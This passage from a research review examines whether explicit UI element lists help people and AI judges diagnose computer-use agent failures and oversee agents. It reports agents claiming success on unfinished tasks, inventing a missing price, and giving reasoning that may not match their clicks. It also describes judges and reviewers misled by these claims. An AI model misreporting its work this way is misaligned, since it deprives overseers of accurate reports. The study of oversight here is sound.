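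Such a log is useful only if the harness saves the exact structure the agent received, the screenshot, and the time of each. If the harness fetched the DOM again after the sale, the new copy would show 97, and the error would look like the model's misreading. A program can find the mismatch by comparing the original structure with the original screenshot, without any insight into the model.

An element list helps explain an agent's actions only if the agent depends on it, but then any error in the list will carry over into those actions. A developer who enforces a bottleneck, so that the agent can act only through the list, therefore needs a separate check of the list against the screen.

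### Why did false descriptions barely hurt in the UILoop study?

When Li and colleagues gave models false element descriptions, average scores fell by only 1.4 to 6.2 points. This seems to conflict with the gaps of 0.30 to 0.75 in the other study. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The answer format probably accounts for much of the difference. Li and colleagues' models gave click positions as coordinates and could find them in the screenshot. In the comparison of formats on AndroidWorld, swapping labels raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate from 43% to 50% when it answered with coordinates, and from 2% to 100% when it answered with a text label. The 7-point rise is close to Li and colleagues' result for the same model, whose click accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.5%.

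The studies also used different measures. Each probe in the structure study has one false answer, and the researchers counted how often the model gave it. Li and colleagues measured the drop in click accuracy. GPT-4o-mini had few correct clicks to lose, so it could have copied a false position every time and still lost less than 7 points. Recording where its clicks landed would show whether it copied the false positions.

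The false web labels were also plausible, since they came from elsewhere on the same page, and each pointed to a specific wrong answer. Li and colleagues' false descriptions may have been less convincing. A false description that doesn't make another element look right is unlikely to change where a model clicks.

In both studies the text came from outside, so neither result applies directly to an agent that has learned to write its own list. UILoop's reward for good lists may have taught the agent to depend on them, or only to produce them alongside good actions. Qwen3-8B seems to have done the latter with its fact-checking structures.

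## Do explicit elements make failures easier to diagnose?

If an agent relies on its element list, the list can help a developer explain a click. Explaining a failed task is harder, because a run may have dozens of steps and the mistake may occur many steps before the end.

### What a diagnosis has to establish

A failure often shows up as something like a wrong chart or an unsaved file. Diagnosing it requires finding the root-cause step, the earliest step whose mistake led to the failure, and deciding what kind of mistake it was. The agent may have misread the screen (a perception error) or made a grounding or planning error. The environment may also be at fault, for example when a website is down.

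*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a spreadsheet program. The agent had to add a row of monthly totals and draw a line chart. At step 21, it wrote that "Points and Lines" was the current chart type, although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. It then continued through the chart wizard and produced a chart with points but no lines. Two annotators independently labelled step 21 as the root cause and classified the mistake as a misreading of the screen.

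That label depends on the agent's sentence. Without that sentence, the log would show only that the agent continued through the wizard. An agent might do that because it misread the dialog, never checked the chart type, or forgot that the user wanted lines. An element list could also have revealed the misreading, but only if it included each element's state. The entry "Points and Lines, selected" would contradict the screenshot, which would expose the error, whereas "Points and Lines" alone would be accurate.

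### Where 204 failed runs went wrong

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues collected 204 failed OSWorld runs by three agents. For each run, annotators picked one root-cause step and one of 30 subtypes of error, grouped into five categories:

| Category | All 204 runs | Claude 4.5 Sonnet (144) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (30) | Qwen 3.5 (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reasoning and control | 110 (54%) | 76 (53%) | 15 (50%) | 19 (63%) |
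| Perception | 36 (18%) | 25 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 3 (10%) |
| Grounding and interaction | 25 (12%) | 11 (8%) | 6 (20%) | 8 (27%) |
| Others (impossible tasks) | 20 (10%) | 19 (13%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| External or system | 13 (6%) | 13 (9%) | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the subtype definitions, an accurate element list with a stated target could directly expose only 43 of the 204 failures, or 21%. In 22 of these, the agent invented, misread, mixed up or overlooked something on the screen, and in the other 21 it aimed at the wrong place or element. In another 14 failures, the agent read the screen correctly but misunderstood what the content meant for the task. A list that describes what each element does might expose those too, raising the share to 28%.

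The largest subtypes of reasoning failure were splitting the task into the wrong steps (23 cases), wasting steps on a poor strategy (21) and misjudging whether the task was finished (18). A list of buttons will rarely reveal a missing subtask, but if the list matches the screen and the click lands on the intended element, the developer can stop looking for a perception or grounding error and examine the plan.

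All three agents are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may have a different mix of failures. Grounding errors were already less common in Claude's runs than in those of the other two agents, but the samples for those two are small.

### How well people and models agreed

Two researchers labelled each run separately before discussing it. They chose the same step in 85.8% of runs, the same category in 94.6% and the same subtype in 85.8%. So people can diagnose these failures fairly consistently, at least when they can see the screenshots with the clicks marked, the agent's reasoning and text from the accessibility tree.

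Both annotators could see a diagnosis proposed by a debugging model, which may have made them more likely to agree. They probably rejected many of the model's diagnoses, since these seldom matched the final labels.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of automatic diagnosis. In the simpler one, a model receives the written record of the whole run and the last few screenshots, and answers in one go. In the other, called CUADebugger, the model chooses which steps to inspect and sees the screen before and after each one. These are the shares of Claude's 144 failed runs on which each model agreed with the human labels, first with the simple method and then with CUADebugger:

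| Debugging model | Category | Exact step | Exact step and subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% → 53.5% | 20.8% → 29.2% | 11.1% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44.4% → 57.6% | 23.6% → 25.0% | 7.6% → 14.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.3% → 61.1% | 22.2% → 29.2% | 4.9% → 15.3% |

CUADebugger did better on every measure, but its scores were still low. A program that always answered "task reasoning and control" would get the category right in 52.8% of these runs. The simple method did worse than that program with all three models, and Gemini with CUADebugger beat the program by only one run. Results were mixed on the 60 runs by the other two agents. The comparison can't show which part of CUADebugger helped, because CUADebugger changes both the screenshots the model sees and the way the model works through the run.

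### Does a diagnosis help the agent recover?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis helps an agent succeed on a second attempt. They replayed Claude's failed runs up to just before the root-cause step and let Claude continue. With only the history of its earlier actions, Claude completed 13.89% of the tasks (20 of 144). With a diagnosis from CUADebugger and notes from earlier debugging sessions, it completed 29.86% (43). With a human diagnosis, it completed 31.94% (46).

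The diagnosis may not explain all of the improvement. In the guided runs, but not in the runs with history alone, helper programs read the screen after every action and gave Claude the visible text, boxes around matching text, and a predicted position for its target. This help was close to an explicit element step, and it could have made Claude's second attempt more accurate regardless of the diagnosis.

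Another result supports the same conclusion. Claude completed 28.47% of the tasks when it restarted from the step that Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked, with Gemini's diagnosis and no notes from earlier sessions. That is close to the result with human diagnoses, although Gemini matched the human step and subtype in only about a fifth of runs. Either a diagnosis can be useful without matching the human one, or the helpers accounted for much of the success. Adding the helpers to the runs that had only history would distinguish between these explanations.

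Fixing the root cause was often not enough. According to a judge model, 67 of the runs guided by CUADebugger avoided the original mistake, so at least 24 of those runs still failed. An agent can make many other mistakes in a long task, and a label for one step can't cover them all.

### One failure, several names

A developer should check that an agent failed before asking why. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and 23 of them contained no mistake by the agent. In 16, the agent had completed the task and the scoring program was wrong. In the other seven, the task was broken. One, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

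Among real failures, the share that a study attributes to perception or grounding depends heavily on its definitions:

| Study | Perception | Grounding | Labels per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Misreads, misunderstands or overlooks visible content: 18% | Knows the operation but uses the wrong place or the wrong kind of click: 12% | One |
| *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* | Misreads the current screen: 73% | Intends the right target and misses it: 28% | Several |
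| Dong, Ma and colleagues | No such category | Has a plausible intention but picks the wrong position or control: 7% | One |

The figures from *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* are for GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld and are shares of all tasks, including the few that succeeded. Most failures in that paper have more than one label, so its 73% for perception doesn't conflict with the 18% in *CUADebug*, where annotators had to pick a single cause. Dong, Ma and colleagues have no separate category for misread screens, which can only be classed under planning, execution or checking.

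Different papers can label the same behaviour differently. Suppose an agent keeps clicking a button and nothing happens. Under the labelling instructions in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, this is a grounding error if the agent had the right target in mind. Dong, Ma and colleagues call it a failure to notice feedback, which was their most common type and accounted for 36 of 122 genuine failures. One of their agents clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". In *CUADebug*, repeated clicking could count as a redundant strategy, which is a reasoning error.

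An element record would help here by showing whether the clicks fell inside the button's box, which doesn't depend on the category. If they fell outside, the agent was aiming badly. If they fell inside, the button didn't respond or had no action to perform, and the agent's mistake was to keep clicking.

Models don't produce consistent categories on their own either. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro build its own taxonomy four times, taking the failures in a different order each time. No subtype name appeared in more than one taxonomy, although some of the underlying distinctions overlapped.

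### Diagnoses that depend on the agent's own words

A click position doesn't show which element the agent intended to use, so researchers use the agent's written reasoning to tell a perception error from a grounding error. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, the AI judge may label a failure a grounding error only when that reasoning identifies the correct target.

This rule would never count a miss as a grounding error if the screen-to-action agent wrote nothing before it clicked, however badly it aimed. The miss would go into another category or stay unlabeled. An agent that explains itself clearly would seem to make more grounding errors than a silent one with the same aim. Part of any difference in grounding errors between two agents may therefore come from how much they write.

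The rule also assumes that the reasoning is faithful. Suppose that, in the toolbar example, the agent writes "I will click Save As" and clicks the dividing line at x = 165. Under the rule, this would be a grounding error. But the model may have written the sentence because "Save As" usually sits beside "Save", and clicked the line because it misidentified the line as an Italic button. The error would then be in perception, and a developer who trained the model to aim better would be fixing the wrong problem. Execution gaps, which are mismatches between reasoning and action, raise the same problem because they show that the text and the click disagree but not why.

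AI judges appear to rely on the agent's text even when they have the screenshots. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can tell whether a run succeeded, using 1,019 runs with human verdicts. Removing the agent's reasoning and the text of its actions changed 22.7% of the judges' verdicts, while removing only the reasoning changed 11.6%. Varying which screenshots the judges saw changed 5% to 7%, about the same as rerunning a judge with some randomness. The judges' most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete, often after the agent had claimed success.

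On the 284 hardest runs, the judges were worst at catching failures caused by perception errors. Planning errors were easier to catch, probably because they often show up in the text. The judges only decided whether each run succeeded, not why it failed, but a debugging model would get much the same material and could easily have the same weakness.

An element list that the agent writes could make failures easier or harder to diagnose. It puts the agent's reading of the screen into words, which a judge can compare with the screenshot, but a false list can mislead a judge who doesn't make the comparison. A list from the accessibility tree or a separate parser is safer because the agent didn't write it, though it doesn't show what the agent noticed.

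### Locating failures without explaining them

A developer with thousands of failed steps may first want to know where they occur. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, do this without an element record. They group screens into states by what a user can do there, so two product pages that look different count as one state if both serve to buy an item. They then combine many recorded runs of the same app or website into a graph of states and the transitions between them, and calculate two success rates:

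C(s) = successful executions at state s / visits to state s

T(s, s′) = successful executions of the transition from s to s′ / attempts at that transition

The second rate, T, can distinguish agents that have the same C. In an invented example, two agents each fail on half of their visits to the directions page of a maps app. One fails when it enters a second address, which keeps it on the same page, and the other fails when it opens the route. C is 50% for both, but T shows that they fail on different actions.

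Across eight agents and six apps and websites, the worst 20% of states accounted for 60.4% of failures on average. This is partly because agents visit some states more often than others. In three apps that Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined, the most visited quarter of states accounted for 51.57% of all steps, so an agent that was equally likely to fail at every step would still have about half of its failures in those states.

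Their test of guidance is better evidence that the problem states matter. Giving agents extra advice only at those states raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points, while giving it everywhere lowered it by 3.2. The researchers measured the first gain on the same runs they had used to find the problem states, and on fresh runs it was 1.88 points. Of 36 combinations of agent and task, 17 improved, 16 stayed the same and three got worse.

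*GUITAR* can show a developer that an agent often fails on the directions page, but the reason might be a tiny icon, a misread label or a bad plan. An element record could help the developer identify the cause. The two methods would work well together, because the developer would need to read the element records for only a few problem states instead of every step.

### Separating the target, the action and the check

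Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) argue in *TACTILE* that explicit elements make failures easier to trace to a cause. In their view, an agent that works from screenshots merges three decisions: which element to use, how to operate it, and what would confirm success. When a step fails, the log doesn't show which decision was wrong.

TACTILE is a software layer that keeps them apart. It builds a list of possible targets from the accessibility tree, from text recognition and, where those fail, from regions of the image, and it records the source of each entry. The agent picks a target, TACTILE operates it, and a new observation checks for the expected change. The log is meant to let a developer distinguish five cases:

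- The target was missing from everything TACTILE observed.
- TACTILE observed the target but left it off the shorter list for the agent.
- The target was on that list but in the wrong place in the ranking.
- The agent picked the right target, but TACTILE operated it in an unsuitable way.
- The action worked, but nothing confirmed it.

In the toolbar example, the full record might contain both "Save" and "Save As", while the agent's list contained only "Save". The fault would then be in the filter, and retraining the model would not fix it. The log is reliable evidence for this because ordinary software did the filtering and recorded the result. The log still does not show why the agent made its choices.

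Liu, Zhong and Shi measured task success, not whether these logs help developers attribute failures more accurately. Success rose from 41.1% to 50.0% for the coding agent Codex on a set of macOS tasks. In a comparison of four agents, they counted a task as solved with TACTILE if any of three attempts succeeded, one of which did not use TACTILE, so the score could not have gone down.

These logs can get long. In a task in the video-call program Zoom, TACTILE kept 52 candidates at the start, and one later snapshot contained 468 elements after a date picker opened. The claim that the logs make failures easier to attribute is reasonable, but so far it is only an argument.

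### An action that contradicts the element list

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent for everyday work on Windows and recorded 1,258 commands over three weeks. At each step, the model received a screenshot and the program's tree of elements, and had to return the name, type and position of the control to use. The log therefore contains both the available elements and the model's choice, so the two can be compared.

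In one trace, the tree lists "Layout" as a tab button, but the model's action labels it with an incompatible control type. A developer can find this conflict by comparing the two fields, without interpreting the agent's reasoning. If the action contained only a coordinate, there would be no control type to compare.

The conflict proves that the action was invalid but doesn't explain why the model produced it. The model may have misread the tree, relied on what it remembered of another program, or made a mistake in the output format. In a second trace, a user asked for a comment in Word, and the model went to the Review tab, as Microsoft's instructions recommend, although the interface offered the command under Home. The developer can therefore rule out a missing command. Kodandaram and colleagues conclude that the model followed a learned procedure instead of the interface. This is likely,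 but they did not test it by changing the interface.

Supplying the tree did not eliminate such errors. Of the 597 commands that GPT-5 failed to complete in full, 147 (24.6%) involved what Kodandaram and colleagues call a grounding error. Their category includes invented control names and types as well as misplaced coordinates, whereas *CUADebug* would count an invented control as a perception error. The study had no runs without the tree, so it can't show how many errors the tree prevented.

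A list of current elements was less useful for another 128 failures (21.4%), in which the agent had to open a menu or dialog to reach the right control. For example, agents could choose Word's narrow margins from a menu but failed to open the dialog for custom margins. A reader can use the list to confirm that the control wasn't visible yet, but has to know the program to work out that the agent should have opened the dialog.

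### The missing comparison

None of these studies asked people or models to diagnose the same failures with and without an element record. Jahin and Parvez marked the candidate elements in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, which changed the agent's task but not the evidence available for diagnosing its failures. The annotators in *CUADebug* had text from the accessibility tree, which is not among the listed outputs of the debugging models' inspection tool. But people and models differ in so many other ways that the gap between their diagnoses can't show whether the tree helped.

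Researchers have run this kind of comparison with other evidence. Dong, Ma and colleagues took the screenshots away from two AI judges, which changed 12 of one judge's 150 verdicts and 13 of the other's. Without screenshots, the judges also found fewer of the runs that a benchmark had wrongly scored as failures. One found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Sun, Cheng and colleagues instead removed the agent's text. Hiding and restoring an element list to make the same comparison would be no harder.

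Getting reference diagnoses that people can trust is harder. Dong, Ma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their AI judges scored 0.71 on whether the agent had really failed, but only 0.41 on why it failed.

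## Do people catch more errors when they can see the agent's steps?

AI judges often disagree with people about why an agent failed. An ordinary user has a harder job, because they must decide whether to accept the agent's work without being told that it failed. Researchers can test whether a record of the agent's steps helps by measuring how many errors people catch with it, how long they take, and how confident they are when they are wrong.

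### Errors that people missed with the full record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising an agent that browses the web and runs code. The interface shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots that users can open from the matching line. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

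Participants first ran three tasks side by side and could step in whenever they liked. Excluding runs with technical problems or too little time, the person and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, a list of tuna appetisers in 5 of 10, and the savings from an aquarium pass in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

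Nine of the 12 complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long or repetitive. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier studies in which more detail about an agent's actions sometimes made its behaviour harder to understand.

An element list would have helped with only some of these errors. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart. The cart held two, which a list taken from the page itself would have shown. In the aquarium task, even with a perfect list of every price on the page, the reader would still have had to notice that the youth price was missing.

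### A reasonable process can hide a wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three shorter records. Participants, eight of whom had been in the earlier study, reviewed finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

- **Flowchart** showed the main actions as connected boxes.
- **Citation** gave the answer with a short justification, in which underlined phrases opened screenshots.
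- **Specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Record | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

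For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The ranking is only suggestive, because each design had its own three tasks and the Specification tasks may have been easier. Participants also spent the most time on Specification and returned to the full record most often when using it, so extra checking could explain part of its lead.

Six participants wrote or said that they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A process can have reasonable steps and still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one of them incorrectly. A flowchart of the aquarium task might read "find ticket prices, find pass prices, compare", and every box would make sense whether the agent had found the youth price or invented it. Flowchart shows the most process and the least detail, which fits its low score on wrong answers.

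The mere presence of evidence persuaded other participants, one of whom accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". But people also struggled when they couldn't see the agent's process, and some found Specification disconnected from what the agent had done. Participants used the process both to find errors and to excuse them.

### Faster checking, more confidence, the same errors caught

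For the final study, the researchers built an interface around Specification. It kept Magentic-UI's full record and added the requirements, the assumptions, and highlights on the text and screenshots. Clicking a requirement opened the evidence for it. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

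Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper reports averages and percentages, and the counts below are the ones that reproduce them:

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
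| Confidence (1–7) when catching an error | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with the new interface as without it. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two judgements out of 48, because participants rejected two fewer correct answers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results:

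g = correction for small samples × (average with new interface − average with ordinary record) / standard deviation

When people caught an error, they did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the effect size (g) was about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen check with the new interface would be faster than one without it about 68% of the time. Over all judgements, including the mistaken ones, the saving was only 12 seconds (g = −0.29). With the new interface, accuracy was slightly higher (g = 0.18), and people were considerably more confident when they missed an error (g = 0.85).

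These estimates are imprecise because only 12 people took part. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for the time spent catching an error, so there may be no saving. For confidence in missed errors, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Both intervals were calculated as if judgements by the same person were independent, so they may be too narrow. Although the interfaces tied on errors caught, one may still be better, because with 24 wrong answers each, the data fit a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction.

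The confidence scores are still worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was correct (5.1) than when it was wrong (3.6), so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in correct (4.7) and wrong (4.8) answers. If that result held up in a larger study, the interface would have removed a warning that could prompt people to recheck the answer.

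The researchers suspect the green ticks contributed to this result. They wrote the requirements and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent falsely claimed to have met also got a tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have made accuracy more similar across the interfaces, but few people would make that effort in everyday use.

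### Would an element list help people check, or only reassure them?

Participants in the final study often checked the parts of a task that had an obvious right answer. Nine checked the arithmetic and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, but errors elsewhere went unnoticed. A list of interface elements encourages such checks. A reviewer might find "Save As" on both the list and the screenshot and accept the step, even though the user wanted to overwrite the original file.

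This could happen often with UILoop, because most of its errors were in using the elements rather than listing them. Without a user study, nobody knows whether its lists would help people notice those errors or distract people from them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show in detail how checking can fail, though they studied programming rather than screen use. Thirty-six people each worked with an AI agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not detect.

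Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. Their check produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

One task shows why the kind of check matters. The code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, confirming that a listed button exists does not show whether the agent chose the right one. A reviewer would learn more by comparing the chosen button with the instruction and with the alternatives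 on the screen.

An obvious fault seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the same happens with computer-use agents, a long run of accurate element lists could make reviewers less likely to spot a false one.

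### Watching the agent instead of the page

A record of the agent's steps can also change where people look. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, designs that push users into choices they may not want, such as a pre-ticked consent box. They built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on these sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. When supervising, they watched recordings that showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and could let the agent continue or stop it.

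Supervised runs avoided the dark pattern more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often on four, and less often on two. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the consent box and similar defaults, but fell from 40% to 25% for a page that falsely implied users had to register. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

Much of the improvement may be due to Operator rather than its supervisors. When the researchers tested the agent alone, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were the only tasks on which supervised runs avoided the pattern less than 90% of the time.

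Supervisors also seemed to notice less of the page. They reported no dark pattern on 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. That gap could be chance, but the interviews also suggest that supervisors noticed less. Several participants had looked only at the item or browser tab that the agent selected, and one had not seen the other products. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. Thirteen participants also had to guess why the agent made its choices, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product.

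These results about screens also bear on how long an element list should be. A list of about two key elements per screen, as in UILoop's training data, is quick to read, but it could focus a reviewer's attention on the agent's path and away from the ticked box beside it. A full list would include the box, but among dozens of other entries. Marking the chosen element and its nearest alternatives might work as a compromise, though none of these studies tested it.

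### Finding the fault and repairing it

People can have trouble explaining a failure even when they know the agent failed. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave six people recordings of failed web tasks along with the agent's workflow. They took about 15 minutes to find the problems in three runs, although the agent usually needed less than three minutes for such a task. They paused and replayed the recordings, and were often unsure what had caused the failure. One participant could not tell whether a click on a search box had failed because of the agent or a fault on the website.

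A named target would have made some of these errors easy to see. On Booking.com, the agent tried to add adults by pressing the "+" beside "Children". The click's coordinates would mean little to a reader, but a target named "increase number of children" contradicts a request for more adults.

ReUseIt adds checks to an agent's workflow. After the agent types a date, for example, a model checks the screenshot to see whether the field shows that date. If it does not, the agent tries again, and after repeated failures it asks the user for help and explains what went wrong. Liu and colleagues had nine people compare ReUseIt with two simpler versions of the agent. Seven of the nine found ReUseIt's messages helpful for understanding the agent, compared with five for a version that followed a general plan. Participants also gave 9 pieces of guidance with ReUseIt and 17 with each of the other versions.

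These ratings don't show that people caught more errors. ReUseIt's agent also succeeded in about 87% of runs on these tasks, compared with 68% for the version with a plan and 28% for the version with neither. People may have rated its messages more highly, and offered less guidance, because less went wrong. One participant liked that the checks made it unnecessary to watch the agent closely, but this helps only as long as the checks catch the errors.

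*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens after someone finds an error. Plover keeps the agent's plan visible, and a user can edit the remaining steps, type a correction, or draw on the screenshot to mark the right element. All six people who tried an early prototype found drawing more precise than words for pointing to a place on the screen.

The researchers then ran Plover without help on 38 desktop tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had reportedly failed. It did not fully succeed on 26. When the paper's first author intervened to guide those 26 runs, an average of twice per task, 17 succeeded completely and another six improved. Typing a correction helped repair 11 of the runs, and marking the screenshot helped repair nine.

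Venkatesan and colleagues present this as an upper limit, since the person making the repairs was an expert on the system and knew that each task had gone wrong before. Some of the 26 might also have gone better on a second attempt by chance, since 12 of the 38 tasks had succeeded without help despite the earlier failures. The study shows that many failures can be repaired once someone has found them, but it did not test whether a visible plan helps people find them. The researchers warn that such a plan may make users accept apparent progress too readily.

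### Studies of marked elements

I have not found a user study that varies only whether people see the agent's interface elements. Among studies that also measured errors, the work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest. In their first study, five participants asked for highlighted elements on the screenshots, and the final interface included highlights that the ordinary record lacked. One person, who had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot, found them especially helpful. But the final interface also added requirements, assumptions and links, so the highlights' contribution can't be isolated. The highlights also marked evidence for the agent's answer, while an element record would mark the controls the agent used.

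*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) is closer in subject but did not focus on errors. Some people building prototype agents turned on a preview that showed each action on the web page, and one said this made it easy to see what the agent was clicking. Participants found the agent's reasoning more useful after a run than during it. These opinions about what is easy to follow don't measure how many errors people catch.

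Liu and colleagues suggest going further by highlighting every element the agent considered at each step, and Tang and colleagues suggest an overlay showing what it read, which options it weighed and which warning signs it missed. Neither team built its proposal. Magentic-UI already draws a rectangle around the element the agent is about to use, which is simple because the action specifies the target. Showing what the agent considered is much harder, because attention maps don't reliably reveal it and a list the agent writes may leave out what mattered. A highlight based on either could lead users to think the agent had carefully inspected an element that it ignored.
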